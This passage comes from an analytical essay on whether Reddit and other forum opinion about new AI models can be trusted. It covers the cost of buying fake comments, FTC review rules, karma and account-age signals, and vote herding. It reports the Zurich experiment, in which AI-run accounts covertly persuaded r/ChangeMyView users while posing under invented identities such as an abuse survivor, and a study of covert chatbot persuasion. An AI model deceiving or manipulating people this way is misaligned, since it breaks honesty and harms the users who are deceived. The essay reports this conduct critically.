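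In 2013, Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission fined Samsung NT$10 million, then about $340,000, for using hired writers and its own employees to praise its phones on local forums and criticise those of its rival HTC. We can't assume that no AI company would do the same, but the evidence falls well short of showing that all praise for new models is paid for.

### What ten comments buy

Suppose n honest users have posted reports about Heron, and a share p of them are favourable. Someone adds f fake favourable reports. The new share is (np + f)/(n + f). Setting this equal to a target share t and solving for f gives

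f = n(t − p)/(1 − t)

If 40 honest reports are evenly split, raising the favourable share to 60% takes 40 × 0.1/0.4 = 10 fake ones, or about $90 on the price list that Vijeh recorded. Larger shifts cost more:

| Target share, starting from 20 of 40 | Fake comments | Cheapest price |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | $90 |
| 70% | 27 | $250 |
| 80% | 60 | $540 |
| 90% | 160 | $1,240 |

The number of fake comments needed rises quickly because together they have to outweigh a fixed number of honest complaints. At 90%, the thread would contain four times as many fake comments as real ones, and somebody would probably notice.

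The calculation assumes that every comment stays up. In the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, which the next section describes, Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the 34 fake accounts within two weeks. If only 13 in 34 bought comments survived, the buyer would need to buy about 26 to keep ten, which would cost roughly $240. On the sites that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested, which did not include Reddit, much of the fake engagement they bought lasted longer than a launch week. After four weeks, 43% of it was still there on X, 56% on YouTube and 79% on Facebook.

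It also assumes that people see the comments, but under Reddit's "best" order a few early upvotes can be enough to make them visible. At two cents a vote, five votes for each of ten comments would cost $1, or $10 if Reddit cancelled nine in ten votes and the buyer had to order ten times as many. Ranking can also make faking opinion cheaper by reducing the number of comments needed. If most readers stop after the top ten comments, and five of those are favourable, one fake comment that pushes out a complaint raises that to six. Real users can vote the fakes down, and often do when a comment reads like an advert.

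General scepticism doesn't remove the incentive to buy fake comments. Suppose a reader assumes that ten of the favourable comments in any thread about a new model are fake, and ignores that many. If Heron's maker did buy ten, the reader adjusts 30 favourable comments out of 50 to 20 out of 40, and correctly sees an even split. But if the maker bought none, the reader adjusts 20 out of 40 to 10 out of 30, and concludes that only a third of users like the model. The reader therefore underrates models from labs that don't cheat, and buying ten comments still raises the reader's estimate of the favourable share by about 17 percentage points. To remove the incentive, readers would have to be able to tell which comments are fake.

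A reader can still give the whole thread less weight. With a correlation of 0.1 between reports, the 40 honest ones carry about as much information as eight independent ones, so a shift from 50% to 60% shouldn't change a careful reader's mind much. The $90 is therefore the price of changing the thread, whereas the first section defined resistance to gaming as the price of changing a reader's belief. That price could be much higher for a careful reader and about the same for someone who just skims the comments.

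### How long the effect lasts

The evidence on whether fake opinions work is better for product reviews than for forums. The Market for Fake Reviews, by Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio, followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups, typically by refunding the purchase. The products' ratings and number of reviews rose while the sellers were recruiting. The study also used a temporary change in how Amazon policed reviews to isolate the effect of the manipulation on sales, and found that it was large.

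The gains mostly faded within weeks after recruitment ended. Average ratings then fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products, presumably because disappointed customers had started writing reviews. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but took more than 100 days on average.

A boost of a few weeks would be enough for many AI models, since readers are most interested in the week of the launch and a successor often arrives within months. But a Reddit thread has less influence on buyers than an Amazon star rating, which is a single number next to the "buy" button, and people can usually try a chatbot for free. I therefore expect manipulation to have a smaller effect on which model people use than on what they buy on Amazon.

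### One thread or the whole conversation

In the simulated attack on Arena by Huang and colleagues, moving a model from second place to first took about 45,000 interactions with the site. Buying ten comments is easier, but they affect only a single thread, whereas everyone who follows AI can see which model is first on Arena.

For a fairer comparison, suppose the Arena attacker pays people $10 an hour and each interaction takes 30 seconds. The attack then takes 375 hours and costs $3,750. (Software would be cheaper, but Arena uses logins and reCAPTCHA to stop it.) The same money would buy ten comments in each of about 42 threads. A popular model's launch easily produces that many threads across Reddit, Hacker News and X, and some contain far more than 40 reports. A thread with 1,000 honest reports would need 250 fake ones, which cost about $1,850. So a single discussion is far cheaper to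 game than Arena, but public discussion as a whole might not be.

I assumed the wages, and the comparison could easily be off several-fold in either direction. Arena's operators can also look for fake votes among all the votes on their site, but when someone spreads fake comments over three sites, each site's operators see only part of the pattern.

### Influence that needs no fake accounts

A lab can get the same result with real people. Suppose ordinary users are evenly split about Heron, and its maker gives early access to 20 people who liked its last model. All 20 post reports, and 16 are favourable. After the launch, 40 ordinary users post reports, and 20 are favourable. Now 36 of the 60 reports, or 60%, are favourable. Ten bought comments would have produced the same share, but here nobody has written anything false. The early reports also get a head start in votes, and may influence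 what later users expect.

Early access has honest uses, since reviewers need time with a model and labs want to hear about faults before the public does. Many reviewers disclose that they had it, but readers still can't tell from the disclosure whom the lab left out. Free credits for using a model raise a similar problem, and a reviewer who depends on them may also hesitate to write something harsh, even if the lab has never asked for praise.

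Payments to video creators and bloggers are more straightforward, since the creator is selling an advert. Under American guidelines, endorsers should disclose any connection that readers wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the recommendation, including money, free products and jobs. But the disclosure is easily lost when a viewer repeats a sponsored video's verdict on Reddit, because the viewer has no sponsor to declare and probably believes what they are writing.

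Employees can post as well. Boris Cherny's role at Anthropic is public, so people who read his replies about Claude Code on Hacker News can take it into account. But at a lab with several thousand employees, ten enthusiastic ones who don't mention where they work could match the $90 purchase, even if nobody told them to post. Some companies do tell their staff to post. In 2019, the skincare brand Sunday Riley settled, without paying a fine, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint that its staff, including its founder, had posted fake reviews of its products on the retailer Sephora's website.

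All of these methods can also be used against a rival, and lowering a popular model's rating takes fewer fake reports than raising it. Lowering the favourable share among n users from p to t takes n(p − t)/t fake complaints. If 32 of 40 users like a rival's model, the formula gives 5.7, so six fake complaints would bring its share from 80% to just below 70%. Raising it from 80% to 90% would take 40 fake compliments. A vague complaint that a model "got worse this week" is also very hard to disprove. There is no public evidence that any of the complaints about Claude or GPT-4 in earlier sections came from competitors.

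### The American rule on fake reviews

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It bars businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or haven't used the product, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It also bars them from buying fake followers and likes to look more influential than they are. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on companies that knew, or should have known, what they were doing.

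The rule defines a review as an opinion published on a site that exists at least partly to collect such opinions, so a Reddit comment might not qualify. But a paid comment presented as a customer's experience would probably count as a testimonial, which the rule also covers. An honest report by someone with early access would not break the ban on fakes, even if the lab carefully chose who got access.

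The FTC began enforcing the rule slowly, sending warning letters to ten companies about possible violations in December 2025, 14 months after it took effect. A letter carries no penalty, but the risk of a penalty still raises the expected cost of a campaign. If the agency treated ten bought comments as ten violations and a court imposed $50,000 for each, the total would be $500,000. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that adds $500 to the expected cost of a $90 purchase, and a famous lab would also risk its reputation. The risk would be much less of a deterrent to a small start-up with no assets, a seller outside the United States, or an anonymous investor who owns shares in Heron's maker.

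## What karma measures

Readers can't easily tell which comments somebody paid for, so many look at the poster's karma. A commenter with 40,000 karma seems more trustworthy than one with 12. That would make sense if people with high karma wrote more accurate reports, or if high karma were hard to fake.

### How three sites calculate it

Zapier's *How to get karma on Reddit* explains that Reddit keeps separate karma totals for posts and comments and adds them together. Sophie (2019), in *How Karma Works*, notes that users have made up theories about the formula because karma doesn't exactly match upvotes.

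Hacker News calculates a user's karma by subtracting downvotes from upvotes, but its *FAQ* says the result is inexact because anti-abuse software drops some votes. High karma doesn't make a user's posts rank higher there.

On LessWrong, karma also makes a user's votes stronger. Each user can cast a normal vote or a strong one, and a guide by jimrandomh et al. lists what they are worth. Some of the steps are:

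| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

It would take nine new accounts to cancel one strong vote by a user with 10,000 karma. This makes new fake accounts much less useful for voting, but it also gives established members more say over who gains karma. The Effective Altruism Forum has a similar system, and *Revisiting the karma system*, a post there, argues that it multiplies groupthink because the most active users tend to be the most committed to the group's beliefs. In a discussion titled *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user complained that a couple of heavy downvotes can quickly bury a reasonable comment deep in a thread. Another comment there credits the system with helping keep moderation sustainable.

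### What goes into the total

The simplest way to get a lot of karma is to post a lot. *Identifying User Profiles Via User Footprints* (Kowsari, 2022) describes a program trained to predict whether a Reddit account had under 100,000 karma, between 100,000 and a million, or more. It was right about 80% of the time, using features such as the number and average length of the account's posts and comments, but not whether they were true. This is weak evidence because the bands are very broad and the paper describes its data poorly, but the result is consistent with karma being a running total.

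Karma also depends on the forum. If 2% of readers upvote a comment about the imaginary model Heron, the comment earns 10 karma in a forum with 500 readers and 1,000 karma in one with 50,000. Jokes do well because readers can enjoy them without having used Heron. In a forum for Heron's fans, praise is likely to earn more karma than an equally careful complaint.

Posting early can also help users gain karma. *An experiment*, by the software company TurnKey Linux, describes a test on Slashdot, an older technology forum with its own karma system. The writer submitted seven posts designed to suit the moderation system. Six got the highest possible score, and the writer's karma went from neutral to the top level in 48 hours. The writer thought early posts had a powerful snowball effect.

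*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only about 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote, although its data don't show this directly. Most comments get no votes and a few get thousands, so one popular joke can earn more karma than years of useful answers.

### What one early vote does

Votes also influence later votes. Muchnik, Taylor and Aral (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured this on an unnamed news site by giving randomly chosen comments a first upvote or downvote and leaving others alone. They needed to choose at random because a comment with a high score may simply be better (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

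The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A planted upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it, and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. A planted downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who wanted to correct it, and the two effects cancelled out. Taylor adds that the planted votes didn't seem to attract a different type of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

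The researchers found this herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about IT, where a thread about an AI model would probably have been posted. This is mildly reassuring, though a launch thread full of rival fans may be more like a political discussion.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes an experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program gave 93,019 new posts an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal odds, and checked the scores four days later. Not counting the planted votes, an upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5%. Posts given the planted upvote were also about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

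For comments, they got nearly the opposite of the earlier result. An upvote made no clear difference to the average score, while a downvote cut it by 37%. They suggest this is because Reddit sorts comments by votes and, at the time, showed only the top 200 by default, so a single downvote could hide a comment in a large thread. The site in the earlier experiment sorted comments by time.

The comment result is less secure than the post result. With equal odds, each of the three groups should have had about 32,200 comments, give or take a few hundred. Instead, 35,704 comments got an upvote and 28,952 got nothing, a gap far too big to be luck. Either the odds weren't equal or some comments went missing from the data, and either problem could account for part of the 37%. The groups of posts were about as even as they should have been.

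Lucky and unlucky first votes mostly even out over hundreds of posts, unless the user immediately upvotes every post from a second account. By Glenski and Weninger's estimate, this would add about 11% to the karma those posts earn from other people, which is less than the user could gain by moving to a bigger forum. Herding probably distorts the score of a single comment more than it distorts a user's karma. If some of the 200 people who upvoted a report about Heron did so because others had, the score represents fewer than 200 independent opinions.

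A newer experiment tested whether recognition has lasting effects on a user. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) studied 2,442 Reddit users. They gave some of them awards worth about a dollar each, with a short message saying why, from either an apparent person or an obvious bot. A control group got nothing. The awards didn't make people post more or bring their later posts more votes or replies, which suggests that a single public award won't lead to a lasting rise in a user's karma. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which followed the comment or post that received the vote.

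### Where readers can check the answers

Nobody seems to have tested whether people with more karma write more accurate reports about AI models. The closest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Its version of karma is reputation, which the site defines as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you" (quoted in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, 2021).

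*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) compares users' reputation with the security of the code in their answers. Of 536 answers that askers had accepted, 45% were insecure. Of 72 posts by "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 reputation, 36% were insecure. With only 72 posts, the true figure for trusted users could easily be anywhere from 26% to 48%, so the difference may be due to chance.

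People who gave secure answers had higher reputation on average, but the researchers called the difference negligible, with an effect size below 0.147. That is the usual cut-off for a negligible effect on a measure called Cliff's delta. If they used that measure, the secure answer's author would have the higher reputation in fewer than 58 of 100 random pairs of one secure and one insecure answer, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

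Security is hard to judge from reputation because insecure code usually still runs. Voters can see that an answer solved their problem, but not that it is vulnerable to attack. Reputation might better predict whether code works. But reports about AI models often have the same problem as insecure code, since readers may upvote a confident description of Heron's abilities with no way to tell what is wrong with it.

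In other ways, reputation on Stack Overflow should be a better guide to correctness than karma on Reddit. Stack Overflow users earn reputation for questions and answers about programming, and readers can test the code. Reddit users also earn karma for jokes, pictures and arguments about football. If reputation is only a weak guide to correctness on Stack Overflow, total Reddit karma is probably a worse guide to whether someone is right about Heron.

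### Total, average or on the subject

Readers could try to get more out of karma by dividing it by the number of comments, or by counting only what someone earned in relevant forums. Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, have earned all their karma from comments:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma | 20,000 | 900 |
| Comments | 8,000 | 150 |
| Karma per comment | 2.5 | 6 |
| Comments in forums about AI models | 40 | 90 |
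| Karma from those comments | 60 | 700 |
| Karma per comment in those forums | 1.5 | 7.8 |

Ana has over 20 times as much karma as Ben, but Ben looks like the better source on AI models by every other measure.

Some evidence supports using the average. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) reports that, among users with the same reputation on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, those who had earned it with fewer answers were more likely to have their next answer accepted. The exception was users with very high reputation, for whom experience seemed to matter more. But acceptance only means that the person asking liked the answer best, and nearly half the accepted answers in the security study were insecure.

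An average can also mislead, because one popular comment can raise it. If 500 of Ben's 700 karma came from one joke about Heron, his other 89 comments average only 2.2. The median, the middle score when his comments are ranked by karma, would avoid this problem.

There is also evidence that expertise doesn't carry over between subjects. *Contextual Documentation Referencing on Stack Overflow* (2019) looks at questions that people answered with links to the official manual for Android, Google's phone software. The median asker of these questions had a reputation of about 1,064, compared with 86 for people who asked the other questions in the sample. The researchers read the questions and found that many of these askers were experts in something else, often Apple's iOS, who needed help with Android.

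Karma earned by discussing AI models is probably the best guide to how much a user knows about them, but it may also be the most biased. Someone who has earned 5,000 karma in a forum for fans of one model has learned a lot about that model and has also spent months saying things its fans like. A reader would do better to look for karma from forums that discuss several rival models.

Reddit shows total karma on the profile, but a reader who wants the other two figures usually has to go through the account's comments. This is much harder if the user has hidden their comments.

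### The Zurich experiment

The best evidence on whether karma is hard to fake comes from an unpublished experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with almost four million users. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and they give a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind.

The team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the steps:

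1. A model filtered out posts that needed knowledge of anything after 2023.
2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three approaches. In the generic approach, the models saw only the post. In the personalised approach, they also got a guess at the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third approach used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas in the past.
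3. The system generated 16 possible replies, and a model chose the best one in a knockout tournament.
4. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment to check that it wasn't harmful.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. According to the abstract, the personalised replies succeeded 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the fine-tuned model's 9%, compared with just under 3% for people.

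These rates probably overstate how persuasive the AI was. They cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts replied to, because the researchers left out posts that later disappeared. The accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of less than 8%, although those comments include follow-ups as well as first replies. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, also criticise the team for not controlling for other bots, and point out that some of the users who changed their minds may have been AI.

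The accounts also collected over 10,000 comment karma, or at least 5.6 per comment. The researchers reported that no user raised concerns that AI had written the comments, though they could hardly know about users who suspected it and kept quiet. Reddit's own systems caught 21 of the 34 accounts.

Many of the comments relied on invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (June 2026), by another group, uses 1,532 of the comments to study how the accounts used such identities to seem authoritative.

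### Why the team didn't publish

The researchers told the subreddit's moderators about the experiment only after they had finished collecting data. The experiment broke the subreddit's rule against undisclosed AI, and the moderators called it psychological manipulation of people who had never agreed to take part. They also objected that the team had added personalisation without a further ethics review. The team falsely told its models that the users had given informed consent.

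Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions, without experimenting on its users.

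The researchers answered that asking for consent would have made the study unworkable and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first saw no reason to suppress the results, because it considered the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had earlier advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Reddit banned all the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised and stopped using the data.

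### Karma as proof of a human author

After this experiment, a few hundred karma is very weak evidence that a person wrote a comment. The 34 accounts earned 10,000 karma, or about 290 each. If the 13 accounts that Reddit's filters didn't catch earned nearly all of it, they had about 770 each. The experiment used models from 2024, and today's models write much better.

Karma per comment is no better a measure, even though it seemed useful for comparing Ana and Ben. Most Reddit comments get no votes, so it would have made the Zurich accounts look like unusually good contributors.

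At the same rate, these accounts would have needed about 18,000 comments to reach 100,000 karma, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI account can easily get there. The work also wasn't fully automatic, because researchers read every comment the accounts made, which would have taken about 60 hours at two minutes each.

It also doesn't show whether such accounts could sell a product. People on r/ChangeMyView ask to hear opposing arguments, which they can judge without knowing who wrote them, but a claim that Heron fixed somebody's database is useful only if it happened. The invented survivors and shelter workers suggest that AI can make up convincing experiences, but none of them had to keep praising the same brand, a pattern moderators look for.

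Giving a delta is also much easier than changing one's beliefs for good or paying for a subscription. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile. One openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, or to about the 64th. A covert chatbot differs from a crowd of fake customers, so this is only a reason for caution in applying the Zurich success rates to product claims.

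### What karma is good for

A karma minimum does make the simplest spam harder. If a forum rejects comments from anyone with less than 100 karma, then at the rate in the Zurich experiment, a new account needs about 18 comments to qualify. A spammer with 100 new accounts would need 1,800 comments, about as many as the whole experiment produced, and each one gives Reddit another chance to catch the account. The spammer could instead buy accounts that already have karma, as the last section described, but that costs money.

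The risk of losing karma should also give people a reason to be honest, but only a weak one. If each downvote removes one point, a user with 10,000 karma loses only half a percent of it when a comment falls to −50. A ban is much worse for someone who has spent years becoming known under one name, but it matters less to someone who bought the account last week for a single campaign.

The same penalty can make honest reports less accurate. A regular in a forum for Heron's fans may keep a complaint to herself because she expects downvotes, or she may soften it, which leads readers to underestimate the problem.

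A low minimum therefore seems more useful than giving extra weight to high totals. Requiring 100 karma rules out accounts that nobody has put any work into, while the difference between 400 and 40,000 mostly reflects how much someone posts and where. Even a low minimum excludes some honest people, such as a programmer who opens her first account because Heron has just deleted her tests.

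## What account age shows

The AI accounts in the Zurich experiment earned their karma within a few months, but nobody can make an account age faster. Someone who decides today to praise Heron, the imaginary model, through fake accounts has to use new accounts, wait for them to age, or buy old ones. Readers will probably notice the new accounts if 30 admirers of Heron all joined last Tuesday and the forum's regulars joined years ago, although a popular launch also brings in honest newcomers.

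### Cheap pseudonyms

The case for distrusting new accounts is older than Reddit. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how well people can cooperate when anyone can escape a bad reputation by changing names. One of their examples is a woman who won sympathy in an eating-disorder chat group with false stories about herself. When the group found her out, she moved on to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse.

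In their mathematical model, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get one point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets two points, and the cooperator loses one. Everyone can look up what a player has done under their current name, but a new name has no history, so nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has changed names. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

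With permanent names, players can keep each other honest by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the last round. A player who cheats then gains one point now and loses two in the next round. With free name changes this stops working, because the cheat comes back as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick show that players can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them. A cheat who changes names has to go through this again, which cancels the gain from cheating.

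If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players need to collect these dues in only about 58% of rounds. The average payoff per round is then

1 − α/(2 − α)

or about 0.95 points, compared with 1 if everybody always cooperated. If a quarter of the players leave each time, it falls to 0.86, because there are more newcomers to mistreat. Forums about AI models probably resemble the second case during a launch, when many people visit only briefly.

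The main result is that, in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than distrusting newcomers. The group could instead trust newcomers until someone misbehaves. But in a large group somebody misbehaves in almost every round, if only by accident, so newcomers would hardly ever be trusted. Letting people change names freely therefore makes some distrust of strangers unavoidable.

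If a forum requires accounts to be 30 days old, a programmer who registers because Heron has just deleted her tests has to wait as long as a spammer does. An entry fee would let her post at once, but Friedman and Resnick note that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep out poorer people. They preferred to give each person a single pseudonym per forum. An intermediary would check the applicant's identity and then sign the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other users would know that the holder had only one such pseudonym on the forum, but not who the holder was.

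### How to get an old account

The model assumes that the person using a name is the one who earned its history. On Reddit, people can skip the dues by buying an aged account, as an earlier section described. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which people trade their names. Trading makes a good reputation a weaker sign of skill, but doesn't make it worthless.

A lab knows roughly when it will launch its next model, so instead of buying accounts, it could register a few dozen a year ahead and leave them unused. A rival responding to a surprise launch can't do this, so a minimum account age hinders hasty campaigns more than planned ones.

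Vijeh quotes a seller that calls its accounts "aged and manually warmed" and says it prepares them for weeks before they first mention a brand. GreenFlux Blog's *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit* alleges that one company's promoters used accounts that were usually three to six months old and had first collected karma with cat pictures and British memes. The blogger inferred this from similarities between profiles, which don't prove that anyone paid. If the allegation is true, a minimum account age of 30 days would have stopped hardly any of these accounts, while a minimum of one year would have stopped most of them, at least until the operators began preparing accounts earlier.

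Cheap campaigns may still rely on new accounts. A moderator quoted by PPC Land wrote that bot farm operators can buy accounts in bulk but find it easier to register many new ones, because bought accounts cost money. Age limits should work fairly well against these operators.

### Brand-heavy accounts in knife forums

Vijeh's September 2026 knife-forum study of 51,129 comments from six subreddits gives some idea of how old suspicious accounts are. Vijeh decided in advance that in a paid campaign, a few accounts should write an outsized share of the brand mentions in threads asking what to buy, and should name the same brand nearly every time. Those accounts should also tend to be young, or have hidden or deleted histories.

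Vijeh used a small language model to find brand names in the comments. He then scored each account's "brand-heaviness", the share of its comments that name a brand, with extra weight for naming the same brand each time. Of the 987 accounts with at least ten comments, he took the 49 with the highest scores, or the top 5%.

These 49 accounts might write many of the recommendations simply because they post a lot. To allow for this, Vijeh shuffled the account names among the brand mentions 1,000 times, which kept each account's number of mentions the same but let them fall in any thread. By chance, the 49 accounts would have written 7.9% of the 1,471 brand mentions in buying threads, or about 116. They actually wrote 11.3%, or about 166. For one brand of chef's knife, their share was 31%, compared with 8% by chance.

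An earlier run of the same test had found nothing. The 49 accounts' share was 7.6%, against the 7.1% expected by chance. Vijeh's program had collected comments soon after each post appeared, before most of the recommendations arrived. He then collected the comments on 3,607 older posts again, which more than doubled the data. The correction was sensible, but it shows that the result depends on having enough comments.

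The flagged accounts had histories that were 4.5 years old and covered 66 subreddits, the same as those of a comparison group. A minimum account age of one year, or even three, would probably have let most of them through.

This concentration doesn't show that anybody paid for the recommendations. Vijeh says that a devoted fan, or an employee posting in their own time, would leave the same signs. A regular who mostly answers shoppers' questions would also appear in buying threads and score high on brand-heaviness, because she has to name brands in most of her comments. Account age doesn't help distinguish such regulars from paid posters, because the 49 accounts' ordinary ages are what we would expect from regulars but could also belong to paid posters who planned ahead or bought old accounts.

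The study left out anyone with fewer than ten comments, so it shows little about accounts used for only one or two recommendations, which a cheap campaign would be most likely to use. Others can recompute the results for buying threads from the published data but can't check the account ages, because Vijeh withheld the usernames. Nobody has shown that forums about AI models behave like forums about knives.

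### What passing an age test is worth

The value of an age test depends on how much rarer old accounts are among fakes than among honest posters. Suppose a reader has 1,000 reports about Heron, of which 100 are fake, and ignores any report from an account less than a year old. Suppose also that 80% of the honest accounts are older than that. All of these numbers are invented. The table shows what happens if 60% of the fake accounts are over a year old, and what happens if only 10% are:

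| | 60% of fakes are old | 10% of fakes are old |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reports that pass | 60 | 10 |
| Honest reports that pass | 720 | 720 |
| Chance that a passing report is fake | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| Honest reports discarded | 180 | 180 |
| Chance that a discarded report is fake | 18% | 33% |

Without the account-age test, a report has a 10% chance of being fake. The test lowers that chance only to 7.7% if most fake accounts are old, but to 1.4% if few are. Either way, the reader throws away a fifth of the honest reports, and most of the reports she throws away are honest.

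The same calculation is quicker with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of fake accounts that have a feature divided by the share of honest accounts that have it. For accounts over a year old, the ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 in the first column and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 in the second. The odds that a report is fake start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 0.75 gives 0.083 to 1, which is a probability of 7.7%.

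The test would be useless at a ratio of 1 and misleading at a higher one. If sellers learned that readers trust old accounts, and 95% of fake accounts were therefore over a year old, a report that passed the test would have an 11.7% chance of being fake. The reader would then do better to ignore age. Nobody has measured the ratio for reports about AI models, and it could easily differ between a cheap campaign and an expensive one.

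### Whom age limits exclude

Many Reddit users open a "throwaway", an account for a single purpose that they can abandon afterwards. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (Guo and Caine, 2025) reports that people use throwaways to share secrets or sensitive information without connecting it to their usual name. It cites earlier research showing that people used 96.3% of throwaways no more than three times. Hardly any of these accounts would meet a one-year minimum age.

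Moderators have some reason to be wary of throwaway accounts. Guo and Caine studied moderation records from 340 subreddits between July and October 2019, and more than half a million posts and comments that stayed up. They found that posts and comments from throwaways were more likely to break the rules, and that moderators and their bots were more likely to remove them. But people can break a forum's rules without saying anything false. Some forums also use bots to reject posts from new accounts automatically, and those removals are no evidence that anything was wrong with the posts. In an earlier study of question-and-answer sites, the same researchers found that anonymous answers were about as good as named ones, although moderators may have deleted the worst answers before the researchers could count them.

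Insiders have an especially good reason to use a new account. Suppose an engineer at Heron's maker knows that the company has quietly switched its customers to a cheaper version. She could lose her job if she posts this under a name that her colleagues recognise. Friedman and Resnick list whistleblowers among the people who benefit from anonymity. Anyone can open an account and pretend to be an engineer, so readers shouldn't believe such a post without further evidence. But if a minimum account age blocks the post, nobody gets the chance to look for any.

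Age limits may also exclude people who join a forum because something has gone wrong. Someone who has just lost a day's work may open an account to ask whether others have the same problem, while a satisfied user has little reason to register. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is, but if it is common, an age limit could give readers a less accurate view of a model even while removing fakes.

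For example, suppose that among the table's 900 honest reports, 60% of those from new accounts are complaints, compared with 30% of those from old ones. That makes 108 complaints from new accounts and 216 from old ones, or 36% of the honest reports. If all 100 fake reports are praise, complaints make up 32.4% of the full set. The age test removes 90 of the fakes but also all 108 honest complaints from new accounts, so 216 of the remaining 730 reports are complaints. That is 29.6%, which is further from the true 36% than the share before the test. These numbers are also invented, and the test would help if new and old accounts complained equally often.

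An account's posting history can supplement its age, but honest people's histories can be thin too. Reagle (2023) found in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* that users of three popular advice forums deleted roughly half of their own posts, most of them within a week. The share is probably lower in forums about AI, because people asking for relationship advice have more to hide than people discussing a chatbot. Still, an old account with few visible posts may belong to an honest person who deletes their posts.

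### Hidden histories

Since June 2025, Reddit has let users hide their posting history. A reader who opens a profile with hidden history can't see whether the account has discussed software for years or spent the past week praising Heron in twelve forums, so they have to rely more on age and karma.

Hiding an account's history also makes its age less useful. An eight-year-old account that posted nothing for seven years and then began recommending one product looks as if it has changed hands, while one that posted steadily looks much less suspicious. If their histories are hidden, readers can't use age to tell the two apart. In a Reddit discussion that PPC Land describes, moderators said visible profiles help them find accounts that suddenly become active after a long silence or post in an odd combination of forums.

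Moderators can see a user's full history, even if it is hidden, for 28 days after the user posts or comments in their forum or writes to them (Stuff, 2025). According to PPC Land, some moderators complained on Reddit that this was too short to follow campaigns that move between forums over longer periods. Warning other forums is also harder, because their moderators can't see the history unless the account has recently been active there too.

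The moderator who described bot farms proposed that Reddit let users hide their histories only once their accounts are a year old. This would hinder operators who register new accounts in bulk much more than those who buy aged ones.

Some readers now refuse to deal with anyone who hides their profile, which seems too harsh because many people have good reasons to hide it. PPC Land quotes a moderator of queer forums who hides their profile because many people had tried to expose their identity and turned up in unrelated discussions to make trouble. People can also hide their history instead of opening a throwaway account. heise online's *Reddit users can now hide posts and comments in their profile* predicts that many people will give up second accounts they opened for privacy. More honest users would then post sensitive things from old accounts, so an age limit would harm them less. Without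 figures for how many honest and fake accounts hide their histories, nobody can say how suspicious readers should be of a hidden profile.

### Checking for a person

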